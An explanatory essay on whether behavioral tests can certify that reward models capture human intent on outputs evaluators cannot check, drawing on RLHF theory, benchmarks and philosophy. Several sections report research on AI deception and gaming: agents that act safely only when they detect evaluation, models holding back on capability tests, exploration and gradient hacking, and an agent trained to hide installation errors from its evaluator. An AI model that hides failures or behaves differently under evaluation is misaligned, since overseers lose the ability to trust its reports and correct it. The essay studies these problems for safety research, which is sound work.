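# Can behavioral tests certify that a reward model captures human intent on outputs no one can check?

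## What is a reward model supposed to capture, and where does checking stop?

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to an AI system's output, usually a prompt together with a reply. The number is meant to reflect how much people would want that output. Developers use reward models to train language models, including the ones behind chatbots. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and no team can read every answer a language model produces during training. So developers collect human judgments on a sample of answers, fit a reward model to them, and use it in place of human judgment on the rest. AI safety researchers don't yet know how far tests can justify trusting the reward model on outputs that are too hard for people to judge.

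Reward models are part of a wider method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model.

### From comparisons to scores

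The raw material is a pile of comparisons. A labeler sees one prompt and two replies and picks the better reply. To turn such picks into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the scores of two items to the chance that a judge prefers one of them:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two replies. Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives reply a 2.0 and reply b 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model assigns an 82 percent chance that the labeler picks a. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeler's choice. If the labeler picked a, the loss is 0.20. If the labeler picked b, which had an 18 percent chance, the loss is 1.70, and training adjusts the model's weights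 to raise b's score relative to a's. A single score has no meaning by itself because, as Lambert notes, only differences count. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also have produced 82 percent.

The reward model is normally a language model too, with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an optimizer repeatedly changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Both methods select for high scores, so they can favor replies that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

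### Predicting labels and capturing intent

The simplest test of a reward model is to hold back some of the labeled pairs and count how often the model gives the higher score to the reply the labeler chose. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, the reward model matched the human choice about seven times in ten, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*. That is close to the rate at which two hired raters agreed with each other, about 73 percent.

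Benchmarks make the test comparable across models. The best-known is RewardBench. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so random guessing would get 25 percent. The best model tested scored 84.1. The researchers used a short program to check whether replies followed instructions like "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, they took the majority answer among many attempts and checked every item by hand. For factual accuracy, they kept a label only when two language models independently agreed on it, and they spot-checked the results. They made off-topic replies by rewriting the prompt, so they knew in advance which replies were worse. In every domain, the label came from something that a person or a program could verify, or that the researchers had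 built in.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey from November, still compares systems on RewardBench and two similar benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. It also describes a more demanding kind of test, in which developers train a language model on the reward signal and examine the result. The two kinds of test can give different results. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model could do markedly worse in reinforcement learning than expected from its benchmark score when it was built on a different model family from the model being trained. Both kinds of test provide behavioral evidence, meaning evidence that comes only from the scores a reward model gives to chosen inputs.

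People want a reward model to capture intent, which is different from agreeing with labels. A model captures intent if its scores follow what the designers or users want, including where they cannot judge for themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest example of the difference. A labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that learns this habit will predict that labeler's next choice very well, but it will give the wrong reply the higher score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the training procedure fits human preferences, while the true reward stays unobserved. It adds that pooling comparisons from many people does not uncover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the votes. Any claim about intent capture must therefore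 specify whose intent, though the difficulty with checking would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing.

As long as better judges are available, the gap between labels and intent is an ordinary quality problem. Someone who knows the subject will notice when a confident answer is wrong.

### The evaluator's horizon

An output is checkable if the available evaluators can judge its quality reliably with the time and tools they have. The evaluator's horizon is the boundary between checkable and uncheckable outputs. It depends on who is evaluating, and fewer outputs can be checkable than one would guess.

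Human reviewers can miss subtle flaws in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and had other contractors review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than AI models trained to write critiques. The researchers thought some people could surely have beaten those models, but OpenAI was using judgments from this pool of reviewers to train ChatGPT, so the relevant limit was what they could catch. The AI critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". Far better reviewers miss bugs too. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found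 a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

A computer can verify each step of a long proof, but a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what mathematicians had been asking. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a proof in the formal language Lean. Lean's checker settles only whether the conclusion follows from the formal premises. One of the results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns a class of infinite-dimensional algebras. Its formal statement was 223 lines long and introduced 22 new definitions. Judging it would take a specialist in those algebras who is also fluent in Lean and has days to spare. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still arguing about what the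 formal proof had established. OpenAI's counterexample to a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, announced in May, was also deep, but the right people had read it. Five mathematicians had worked through it, and they published a human-readable version on the day of the announcement.

Research plans are hard to check because their results take time. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for projects on language models, some written by experts and some by an AI system. Each researcher spent about a hundred hours. Before the experiments, reviewers rated the ideas' expected effectiveness, giving the AI ideas an average of 6.00 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, a similar group of reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from which source, gave the finished AI projects 4.13 and the human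 ones 4.78. With so few projects, that final difference was not statistically reliable, but the AI ideas' scores had clearly fallen further. On most measures, scores before and after were only weakly correlated. A researcher could try out these ideas within three months. If a plan's results took ten years, its initial scores would be just as unreliable, and the results would come too late to correct a reward model.

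AI assistance can extend what people are able to check. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors who worked with an AI critic wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone. But this kind of help also introduces errors, because the critics sometimes described bugs that did not exist. The combined teams made that mistake less often than the AI alone.

### More cases or better judges

A label can be missing because nobody has checked the output or because nobody can. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, illustrates the first case. It uses recorded runs from four platforms, labeled by people. The judges tended to pass unfinished tasks as successes, and their verdicts followed the agent's written account more closely than what was on the screen. On the hardest cases, their accuracy fell to near chance. New reward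 models trained against this specific error matched commercial judges at a small fraction of the cost. People could judge these tasks by looking at the screen to see, for example, whether a file had been saved, but earlier tests hadn't included enough such cases.

Much of the current worry about AI output overwhelming its reviewers is of this sort. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most code changes proposed by AI systems on GitHub receive no review. More reviewer time would shrink that backlog.

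In other cases people have examined the outputs, or easily could, without producing a trustworthy label. In the August proofs, for example, there was little for people to read. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proof against 55.6 kilobytes of statements that needed a human reader, a ratio of 379 to 1. But there was no one who could say whether those statements were right. If testers gave a reward model a thousand more outputs of that kind, they would get more scores but have no trustworthy labels to compare them with.

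Real situations mix a shortage of expert time with a shortage of people able to check the work at all. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) objects to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems because expert attention is finite. Some of those manuscripts need only hours of a competent reader's time, but others may be beyond any current reader. A useful way to tell which shortage applies is to ask whether people could label another thousand test cases. If they could, more testing helps.

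Certifying a property means showing that it holds across a stated range of cases. Testing can also just raise one's confidence that the property holds, which is a weaker result but often a valuable one. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks 900 out of 1,000 randomly drawn and reliably labeled pairs. Its accuracy on pairs from the same source is then roughly 88 to 92 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Someone might reasonably become more hopeful about harder outputs too, but the calculation gives no figure for them because the sample contained none. Certifying that the model captures human intent would require a stated range that includes outputs the evaluator cannot check.

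### Rewards without human evaluators

Developers have a strong incentive to train on outputs no one can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, sort current methods into five levels. At the lowest level, people supply a judgment or an answer for each training case. At the second, a reward model or similar evaluator applies human standards to many cases. Ordinary RLHF combines these two levels. At the third, the reward comes mainly from sources other than human judgment, which can include the language model's own confidence, agreement among its repeated answers, a stored reference text, or the result of running a program. To use agreement, the system samples many answers to one question, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every reply that matches it. A mistake that most of the samples share therefore earns full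 reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards derived from a model's own outputs and found that under prolonged training they worked only for models already specialized in mathematics. The other models learned to raise the reward without getting better at the task.

A more ambitious use of reward models is to judge scientific ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a reward model on pairs of papers, each represented by its title and abstract, with the more cited paper preferred, and then using that model to train another to propose research ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used a similar method in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, and their trained system produced ideas with higher estimated impact than the model they started from. Citations add information that no reviewer has when an idea first appears.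 But they exist only for work that has been published and read, and they measure uptake, which is at best a rough guide to whether an idea was right. For a new proposal, the reward model's score is again a prediction that nobody can yet check.

The argument at issue is that behavioral tests can show a reward model to be right or wrong only on outputs that someone can check. Two reward models may agree on all the tested outputs but disagree on those beyond the evaluator's horizon. So, on this argument, no finite set of such tests can certify that a reward model captures human intent beyond that horizon. Certifying this would also require either evidence from the model's internal workings or an assumption about how its accuracy generalizes.

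## Why can't a finite set of tests settle the uncheckable cases?

Broken into steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A graded test compares a reward model's scores with labels that the evaluators can vouch for.
2. The evaluators can vouch for labels only on checkable outputs.
3. For any reward model that captures intent everywhere, there is another possible reward model that gives every checkable output the same score but ranks some uncheckable outputs wrongly.
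4. Nothing else the evaluators know rules out that second model. In particular, they have no assumption linking scores on checkable outputs to scores on uncheckable ones.
5. Certifying intent capture across a range that includes uncheckable outputs means ruling out every model that fails there.

Conclusion: no set of graded tests can certify that a reward model captures intent beyond the evaluator's horizon.

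Steps 1, 2 and 5 follow from what the words mean. Step 3 is a mathematical claim with a short proof. People who reject the argument usually dispute step 4.

### Two reward models that pass the same tests

Suppose a reward model R captures intent on every output. Write C for the set of checkable outputs, and define a rival, R′:

R′(x) = R(x) if x is in C

R′(x) = −R(x) if x is not in C

With made-up scores for four outputs, the two models look like this:

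| Output | Checkable? | Score from R | Score from R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program that works | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sorting program with an obvious bug | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten-year research plan that would succeed | No | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Ten-year research plan that would fail | No | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The Bradley-Terry formula converts R's scores into an 88 percent chance that the first plan is better, and the scores from R′ into a 12 percent chance.

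A graded test consists of some checkable outputs, the scores the model gives them, the evaluators' labels, and a rule that turns these into a verdict. R and R′ give those outputs the same scores, and the labels don't depend on the model, so the rule returns the same verdict for both. This holds even if the testers choose each test based on earlier results, because both models get the same first result, so the testers choose the same second test, and so on. R′ therefore passes whenever R does, even though it reverses every ranking that R makes among uncheckable outputs.

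The testers can run both models on the research plans and see that the scores differ. But they don't know which plan would succeed, so they can't tell which scores are right.

This proof doesn't depend on the number of tests. More tests reduce the risk of missing an error on a checkable output, but R and R′ would still be tied even if the evaluators labeled every output in C. Even unlimited feedback from the same evaluators can leave ties like this. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that unlimited queries to a model can't certify how it will behave after its next training update.

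### What the proof depends on

The proof works only if the set of possible reward models is rich enough. Suppose every possible reward model computed a × (length) + b × (number of citations), and what people want also followed a formula of this form. Then enough comparisons among checkable outputs would determine a and b, apart from a common scale, and therefore the ranking of all outputs, including those no one can check. R′ could not exist, because no formula of this form changes sign at the evaluator's horizon.

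Large neural networks are not so limited. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) treats it as a standard property of such networks that one can change their behavior on any finite set of inputs and leave it alone elsewhere. Agarwal's main result is that no procedure for verifying an AI system's alignment can have three properties at once: it never certifies a misaligned system, it covers all possible inputs and accepts every aligned system, and it finishes in a practical amount of time. A procedure can have any two of these. One obstacle is finite evidence. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of test inputs, two systems can match on all of them and still differ in alignment, as R and R′ do.

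Agarwal also holds that two systems can differ in alignment even if their outputs match on every possible input, because their internal workings differ. The argument about reward models doesn't depend on this stronger claim. Whether a reward model captures intent depends only on its scores, so two reward models with the same scores everywhere either both capture it or both fail to.

The proof also requires the tests to stay inside C. If a better judge could tell which research plan would succeed, R′ would fail the next test. But C would then be larger, and one could build a new rival that differs from R only outside the larger C.

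The proof works only if nothing links the two regions. A developer who assumes that the reward model applies one standard to all outputs can rule out R′, and that assumption may well be true. For example, training might favor simple rules, and a rule that changes at the horizon looks less simple. But the developer would need evidence for this claim about training other than the test results.

### Three explanations for a good record

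A real reward model probably wouldn't flip its scores just where outputs become too hard for humans to check. R′ only shows that the tests can't rule out every alternative. How much this matters depends on how plausible the alternatives are, which Bayes' rule gives a way to work out.

Suppose the evaluators are considering three explanations of how a reward model works. They initially assign a probability of 0.5 to intent-tracking, where the model scores how good an output is. They assign 0.3 to approval-tracking, where it scores how good the output would look to them, and 0.2 to the possibility that it simply gives longer outputs higher scores.

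They now test it on checkable pairs in which the shorter reply is better, and it picks the better reply every time. A model that preferred length would have picked the longer one, so the third explanation drops to zero. The other two both predicted the result, so they keep their proportions:

P(intent-tracking) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625

P(approval-tracking) = 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375

After any further test, the odds between them change according to this rule:

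new odds = old odds × P(result if intent-tracking) / P(result if approval-tracking)

The evaluators judge quality reliably on checkable outputs, so what looks good to them is good. Both explanations therefore predict the same result, the fraction equals 1, and the odds stay at 5 to 3 no matter how many such tests we run.

Random errors slow this process but don't change the probabilities it approaches. If the model follows its rule, whichever rule it is, only 90 percent of the time, the probabilities of the three rules are 0.608, 0.365 and 0.027 after one test, and 0.623, 0.374 and 0.003 after two.

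Testing raised the probability of intent-tracking from 0.5 to 0.625, entirely by ruling out the preference for length. But the 5-to-3 odds of intent-tracking over approval-tracking came from the starting probabilities. Someone who started with 0.3 for intent-tracking and 0.5 for approval-tracking would end at 0.375 for intent-tracking after seeing the same evidence, and no checkable test would bring the two estimates closer.

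A label on an output the evaluators can't check could help distinguish intent-tracking from approval-tracking. Suppose a better judge finds an output that looks excellent to the evaluators but is wrong, and the reward model gives it a low score. If that low score has a probability of 0.9 under intent-tracking and 0.2 under approval-tracking, the first person's probability of intent-tracking rises from 0.625 to about 0.88.

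### A theorem about agents under evaluation

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result about AI agents. An evaluator and an agent take turns, and the record of their exchange is called a history. Under an evaluation regime E, the evaluator can observe only a finite set of histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent would act in every history, observed or not. Its policy, π_θ(a | h, z), gives the probability of action a after history h when the agent also has extra information z.

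The extra information is correlated with whether an evaluation is under way. It might be a phrase in the prompt or the way the questions are formatted. The paper calls an agent "evaluation-aware" if its actions depend on this information, even if the agent doesn't understand that someone is testing it.

Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behavior only on the finite set H_E.
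2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
3. There are two different hypotheses whose policies coincide on H_E and diverge outside it.

Therefore, no test under regime E can show which of those two hypotheses is true. The probability of a given history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the agent's choices, averaged over z. Two policies that agree on H_E contribute the same factors to that product, so any set of test results is equally likely under both hypotheses, and no decision rule can tell them apart better than chance.

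The theorem depends most on the third assumption, which supplies the pair that the theorem shows to be indistinguishable. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative, not a universal impossibility result. If the possible policies were severely restricted, for example to linear ones, behavior could in principle reveal which hypothesis was true. Santos-Grueiro also doesn't claim that testing is useless or that a well-behaved model must be deceptive, and accepts that benchmarks validly measure performance within the range they test. The objection is only to extending the results to the model as a whole. Santos-Grueiro presents a small language model that complies when evaluation is explicitly signaled and follows a different policy elsewhere, to show that such policies can exist in practice.

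The same paper illustrates the problem with a simulation in which agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the evaluation layouts, but they appear only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe route when it detects enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 evaluation runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009 percent and the second in 0.008 percent. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024 percent of runs and the second in 48.4 percent.

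A few evaluation runs without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, though more runs with guardrails would not, because anyone can see an agent walk into lava. The gap in this simulation is therefore just a shortage of test cases. The same is true of an example in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a self-driving car whose safety tests included too little snow. The car meets conditions that the testers neglected and doesn't respond to any sign of evaluation.

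A reward model can also fail without responding to signs of evaluation. A model that tracks approval applies the same rule to every output, in testing and in use, and goes wrong wherever the evaluators would be fooled. Unlike the car's makers, its developers can't fix the problem by running the missing cases, because they would have no reliable labels for the results.

### An experiment where the true model was known

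Researchers usually don't know which explanation of a system's behavior is correct, so they can't measure how often good test results point to the wrong one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, solved this problem by generating the behavior themselves, so they knew the correct explanation.

Avitan and Golan adjusted twenty vision models, neural networks that process images, to predict about 4.5 million human judgments. For each judgment, a person had looked at three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. The adjustment was a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the features a network has already learned. They also matched each model's randomness to that of people, who often disagree on this task. The majority answer among other participants predicts a given person's choice only 67.8 percent of the time. Several of the adjusted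 models came close to that ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

From then on, the researchers used artificial choices. In each simulation, they picked one of the twenty adjusted models as the true one and used it to generate choices. They then fitted all twenty models to those choices from scratch and checked which best predicted further choices about new images. If predictive accuracy identified the true model, that model should have predicted best. They ran 600 such simulations for each amount of data.

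The true model ranked first less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand choices to learn from, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80 percent of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would have been right 5 percent of the time. The mistakes were also systematic. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly ranked first on data that other models had generated, and four of the twenty averaged worse than second place on data they had generated themselves. Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters didn't help, and adding ten more candidates lowered the success rate to about 70 percent.

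These models are easier to tell apart than R and R′, because they make different predictions on cases that someone could test. Avitan and Golan expect that images chosen to make the models disagree would separate them better. They also caution that the exact percentages apply only to this set of models, and they studied only one task. On the other hand, the conditions were unusually favorable, with millions of labeled choices and the true model always among the candidates, which isn't the case when researchers study real brains.

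The main problem was flexibility. The more freely the researchers let the models adjust to the data, the better the models predicted human choices and the harder they were to tell apart. Reward model training is also very flexible, since it can adjust a whole language model to match human labels. High accuracy on held-out labels is therefore weak evidence about which rule the reward model has learned, even when people can check every output.

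### Green emeralds and quus

Philosophers have been building rivals like R′ for decades. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture from the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t. With other invented words, the same observations would fit any prediction.

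Goodman argues that "grue" is no more artificial than "green", even though its definition mentions a time. He introduces a second word, "bleen", which swaps blue and green in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green". Goodman also points out that predicting the future is only one case of the wider problem of getting from any set of cases to others. R′ has the same structure as "grue", with the evaluator's horizon in place of t.

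Saul Kripke gave an arithmetic version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose every number you have ever added was smaller than 57. You believe you meant addition by "plus". A skeptic suggests you meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both functions, so they can't determine whether your answer to "68 plus 57" should be 125 or 5.

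Kripke's skeptic raises a deeper problem than the limits of testing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the skeptic asks whether any fact about your behavior or your mind makes it true that you meant addition. The argument about reward models doesn't raise this doubt, because a reward model computes a definite function. Anyone can run it on a new output and read the score, but it is difficult to know whether that score is right.

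### Does the argument prove too much?

A critic can say that the argument about reward models is just the old problem of induction, and that if it were a reason to distrust tests of reward models, it would absurdly be a reason to distrust all tests. A calculator's makers test it on a tiny fraction of possible sums, and one can always describe a rival function, such as quus, that matches addition on all of those sums and differs on the next. Nobody distrusts calculators for that reason, and the same is true of drugs and bridges.

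The critic is right that R′ by itself is no more worrying than quus, but reward models differ from calculators in two ways.

Unlike addition in the Bayesian example, intent-tracking has a plausible rival. An engineer might give addition a probability of 0.999999 and the rest to quus, a function that matches addition on small sums but differs on larger ones. Tests on small sums never change those odds, but this doesn't matter because the engineer had no reason to take quus seriously. Approval-tracking is a serious possibility because developers train reward models on records of what evaluators approved. It also applies one rule to all outputs, whereas quus changes its rule for large sums. Approval-tracking matches intent-tracking on checkable outputs because evaluators approve of the right things there.

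The other difference is that no one has the labels that would settle the uncheckable cases. Anyone who worries about grue can wait until t and look at an emerald. Anyone who doubts a sum can work it out by hand, and a drug that stops working will leave patients ill. People can risk bold generalizations in these checkable cases because they can see and correct their mistakes. If a reward model overrates research plans that merely look good, its developers may collect thousands more plans and scores without noticing the error.

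Knowledge is still possible without labels. Nobody has directly measured the temperature at the center of the sun, but physicists are confident that it is around 15 million degrees Celsius because they have a well-tested theory connecting what they can observe with what they can't. A comparable theory for reward models would explain how training on checkable outputs shapes the scores of uncheckable ones. With such a theory, developers could reject step 4 of the argument, just as physicists can reject the idea that nature follows different laws wherever instruments can't reach.

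So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the construction alone should cause alarm. Someone can treat approval-tracking like quus if they give it a probability of one in a million, but not if they give it 0.3. The choice between those numbers depends on evidence about how reward models turn out.

### Why tests of ability are easier to trust

AI developers rely heavily on behavioral tests of what a model can do. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, explains why these tests deserve more trust than tests of alignment. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it tried, while an alignment evaluation tests in what circumstances it would try.

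Suppose a model fails a test of some dangerous skill. It may lack the skill, or it may be holding back. Developers can narrow this down by training the model on the same task before they test it. The training penalizes failure, so a model that was holding back should start to succeed. How far one can trust the result depends on the kind of training:

| Training before the test | What could still hide an ability |
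|---|---|
| None | The model recognizes the test and chooses its answers to mislead the evaluators. |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | The model never tries the actions that would succeed, so training has nothing to reward ("exploration hacking"). |
| Examples from the same source as the test | The model influences how training changes it ("gradient hacking"). |

Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would be very hard, because a model would need to know in detail how training affects its own workings. He therefore expects tests that use training examples to remain reliable until models are well into the superhuman range. He trusts tests without training much less, because a model could look for a sign that evaluators can't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to verify but extremely hard to find.

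Training on the task can't fix an alignment evaluation in the same way, because it shows whether the model can learn to do something, while the evaluators wanted to know what it would have done by default. For alignment, Hubinger hopes to rely on evaluations based on understanding a model's internal workings. But he lists their key assumption as "???", because nobody knew how to measure such understanding reliably.

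Testing whether a reward model captures intent is more like an alignment evaluation than a capability evaluation, even though the reward model needn't be hiding anything. Suppose developers trained a reward model on programs with known bugs and found that it learned to spot new ones. They would know that it can recognize bugs, but not whether its scores before that training reflected the bugs themselves or only how the code would look to a reviewer. On uncheckable outputs, they couldn't even test its ability this way, because they would have no reliable labels for training or grading.

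## Would unlimited feedback from the same evaluators help?

The tests discussed so far used only checkable outputs. But evaluators can also give opinions on outputs they can't check, and even a wrong opinion may carry information. Still, if the same evaluators compared every possible pair of outputs as many times as we like, two different accounts of what people want might produce identical feedback. The set of differences between such accounts is called the ambiguity. Its size depends on what the evaluators can see and what the developers know about them.

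### Evaluators who see everything

Most of the theory concerns AI agents that take several steps. A trajectory is the full record of those steps and their results. The agent receives a reward at each step, and the return is the trajectory's total reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest average return. For a chatbot that writes one reply, the trajectory is the reply and the return is its score.

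Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what developers could learn from unlimited comparisons when evaluators see whole trajectories. They assumed that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with returns in place of scores. With unlimited data, developers know exactly how often the evaluators prefer one trajectory to another, so they can use the formula to calculate the difference between the two returns. Repeating this for every pair gives them all the returns, up to a constant added to all of them.

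The rewards for individual steps remain partly undetermined. An agent might earn 3 points for opening a file and lose them at the end of the task, and every total would be the same as if it had earned nothing for the file. But a policy's average return depends only on the totals, so in this idealized case the ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best, and neither does the constant.

The result depends heavily on the exact form of the evaluators' mistakes. Evaluators who never made mistakes would reveal less, because they would always choose the better trajectory, whether it was slightly better or far better. Developers would learn the order of the returns but not how much they differ, which an agent needs to know to decide whether a gamble is worth taking.

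Comparisons collected in one environment also provide no information about situations that can't arise there. Skalse and colleagues note that if the agent later operates in an environment with very different situations, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

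The most important idealization, though, is that the evaluators know how good each trajectory is, apart from random errors, so every output is in effect checkable.

### Evaluators who see only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. Their evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which trajectory produced it. The evaluator then compares the expected returns. Leaving out a constant that sets how noisy the choices are, the formula becomes:

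P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))

Here o and o′ are two observations, and G lists the true return of every trajectory. B is a table of the evaluator's beliefs. Each row gives the probability the evaluator assigns to each trajectory after seeing a particular observation. So (B·G)(o) is the average return the evaluator expects after seeing o.

Standard training ignores the evaluator's beliefs and treats the comparisons as if the evaluator had seen the trajectories themselves. Lang and colleagues prove that if each trajectory always produces the same observation, a reward model trained this way on unlimited data scores each trajectory by how good it looks to the evaluator, which is approval-tracking.

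In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. If the agent tries to install CUDA, it can leave error messages visible or use a command option that hides them. The true returns are 11 if CUDA works, −4 if the installation fails with the error visible, −5 if it fails with the error hidden, and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers.

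A hidden failure produces a log that mentions only the drivers, just like the log of an agent that stopped there. If the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely, the log is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 to them. They value an open failure at −4, so the hidden failure looks better even though it is worse. If half of all installations succeed, the two ways of installing compare like this:

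| Action | True average return | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Standard training therefore favors hiding errors. More comparisons only make it more certain of the 4.5.

A more suspicious evaluator would remove this incentive. If the evaluator assigned more than a 5 in 6 chance to a hidden failure, the silent log would look worse than an open one. But suspicion causes a different problem when the installation succeeds only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, but an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure values that log at −4.4. The same evaluator correctly values an open attempt at its average return of −2.5, so training favors an installation that will probably fail.

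Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by increasing how much the evaluator overestimates it. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that if standard training prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these patterns.

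### What remains when developers know the evaluator's beliefs

Part of the trouble is that standard training ignores B. Developers who knew B could look for a return function that, averaged over the evaluator's beliefs, reproduces the feedback. Theorem 5.2 in the same paper describes all the return functions that would pass this test. A candidate G̃ produces the same feedback as the true return function G exactly when

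G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless, as before. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes to the returns that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. Γ turns rewards for individual states into returns by adding them up along a trajectory, and its image, im Γ, is the set of all return functions that can be built this way. The sign ∩ means that G′ must belong to both sets, so the ambiguity consists of every change that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs and that some assignment of rewards to states could produce.

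The CUDA example has such a change. When the installation succeeds, the log shows success whether or not the agent had turned on error-hiding. The true return is 11 in both cases. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, a return of 22 for success with error-hiding and 0 for success without it also averages 11, so the feedback would be identical. Under this false return function, hiding errors averages 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8.5, while installing without hiding them averages −2. A developer with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs could therefore still train the agent to hide errors.

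Some blind spots do no lasting damage. In another example from the paper, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. But developers can work out the return for stopping from three other trajectories that the evaluator recognizes without difficulty:

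return for stopping after Python = (Python, then a failed NumPy installation) − (a failed NumPy installation without Python) + (doing nothing)

They can then calculate the return for a quiet success from B and the evaluator's rating of the silent log. This works because returns are sums, so a failed NumPy installation reduces the return by the same amount with or without Python. If that amount could vary with the circumstances, the equation wouldn't hold.

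Random noise is also easier to correct for than a blind spot. Suppose a warning light shows green for 80 percent of working programs and red for 80 percent of broken ones, and the two kinds are equally common. An evaluator who sees only the light will value green above red by 0.6 times the true difference in value between a working program and a broken one. If the evaluator's comparisons show a gap of 6, the true difference is 10. But if the light is always green, the comparisons show no gap, and the true difference can't be recovered from them. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for certain kinds of noise and an evaluator who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

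They also ran small experiments with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. For each situation, they trained one reward model in the standard way and another that accounted for the beliefs, using the exact probability of every choice. Then they computed the policy each reward model favored.

| Situation | Best action | Standard training | Training that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: half of installations succeed, 50% suspicion of a hidden failure | Install openly | Hide errors | Hide errors |
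| CUDA: a tenth succeed, 90% suspicion | Stop after the drivers | Install openly | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy: half succeed, 90% trust that silence means success | Install quietly | Stop after Python | Install quietly |
| NumPy: half succeed, 10% trust | Install quietly | Install with a long log | Install quietly |

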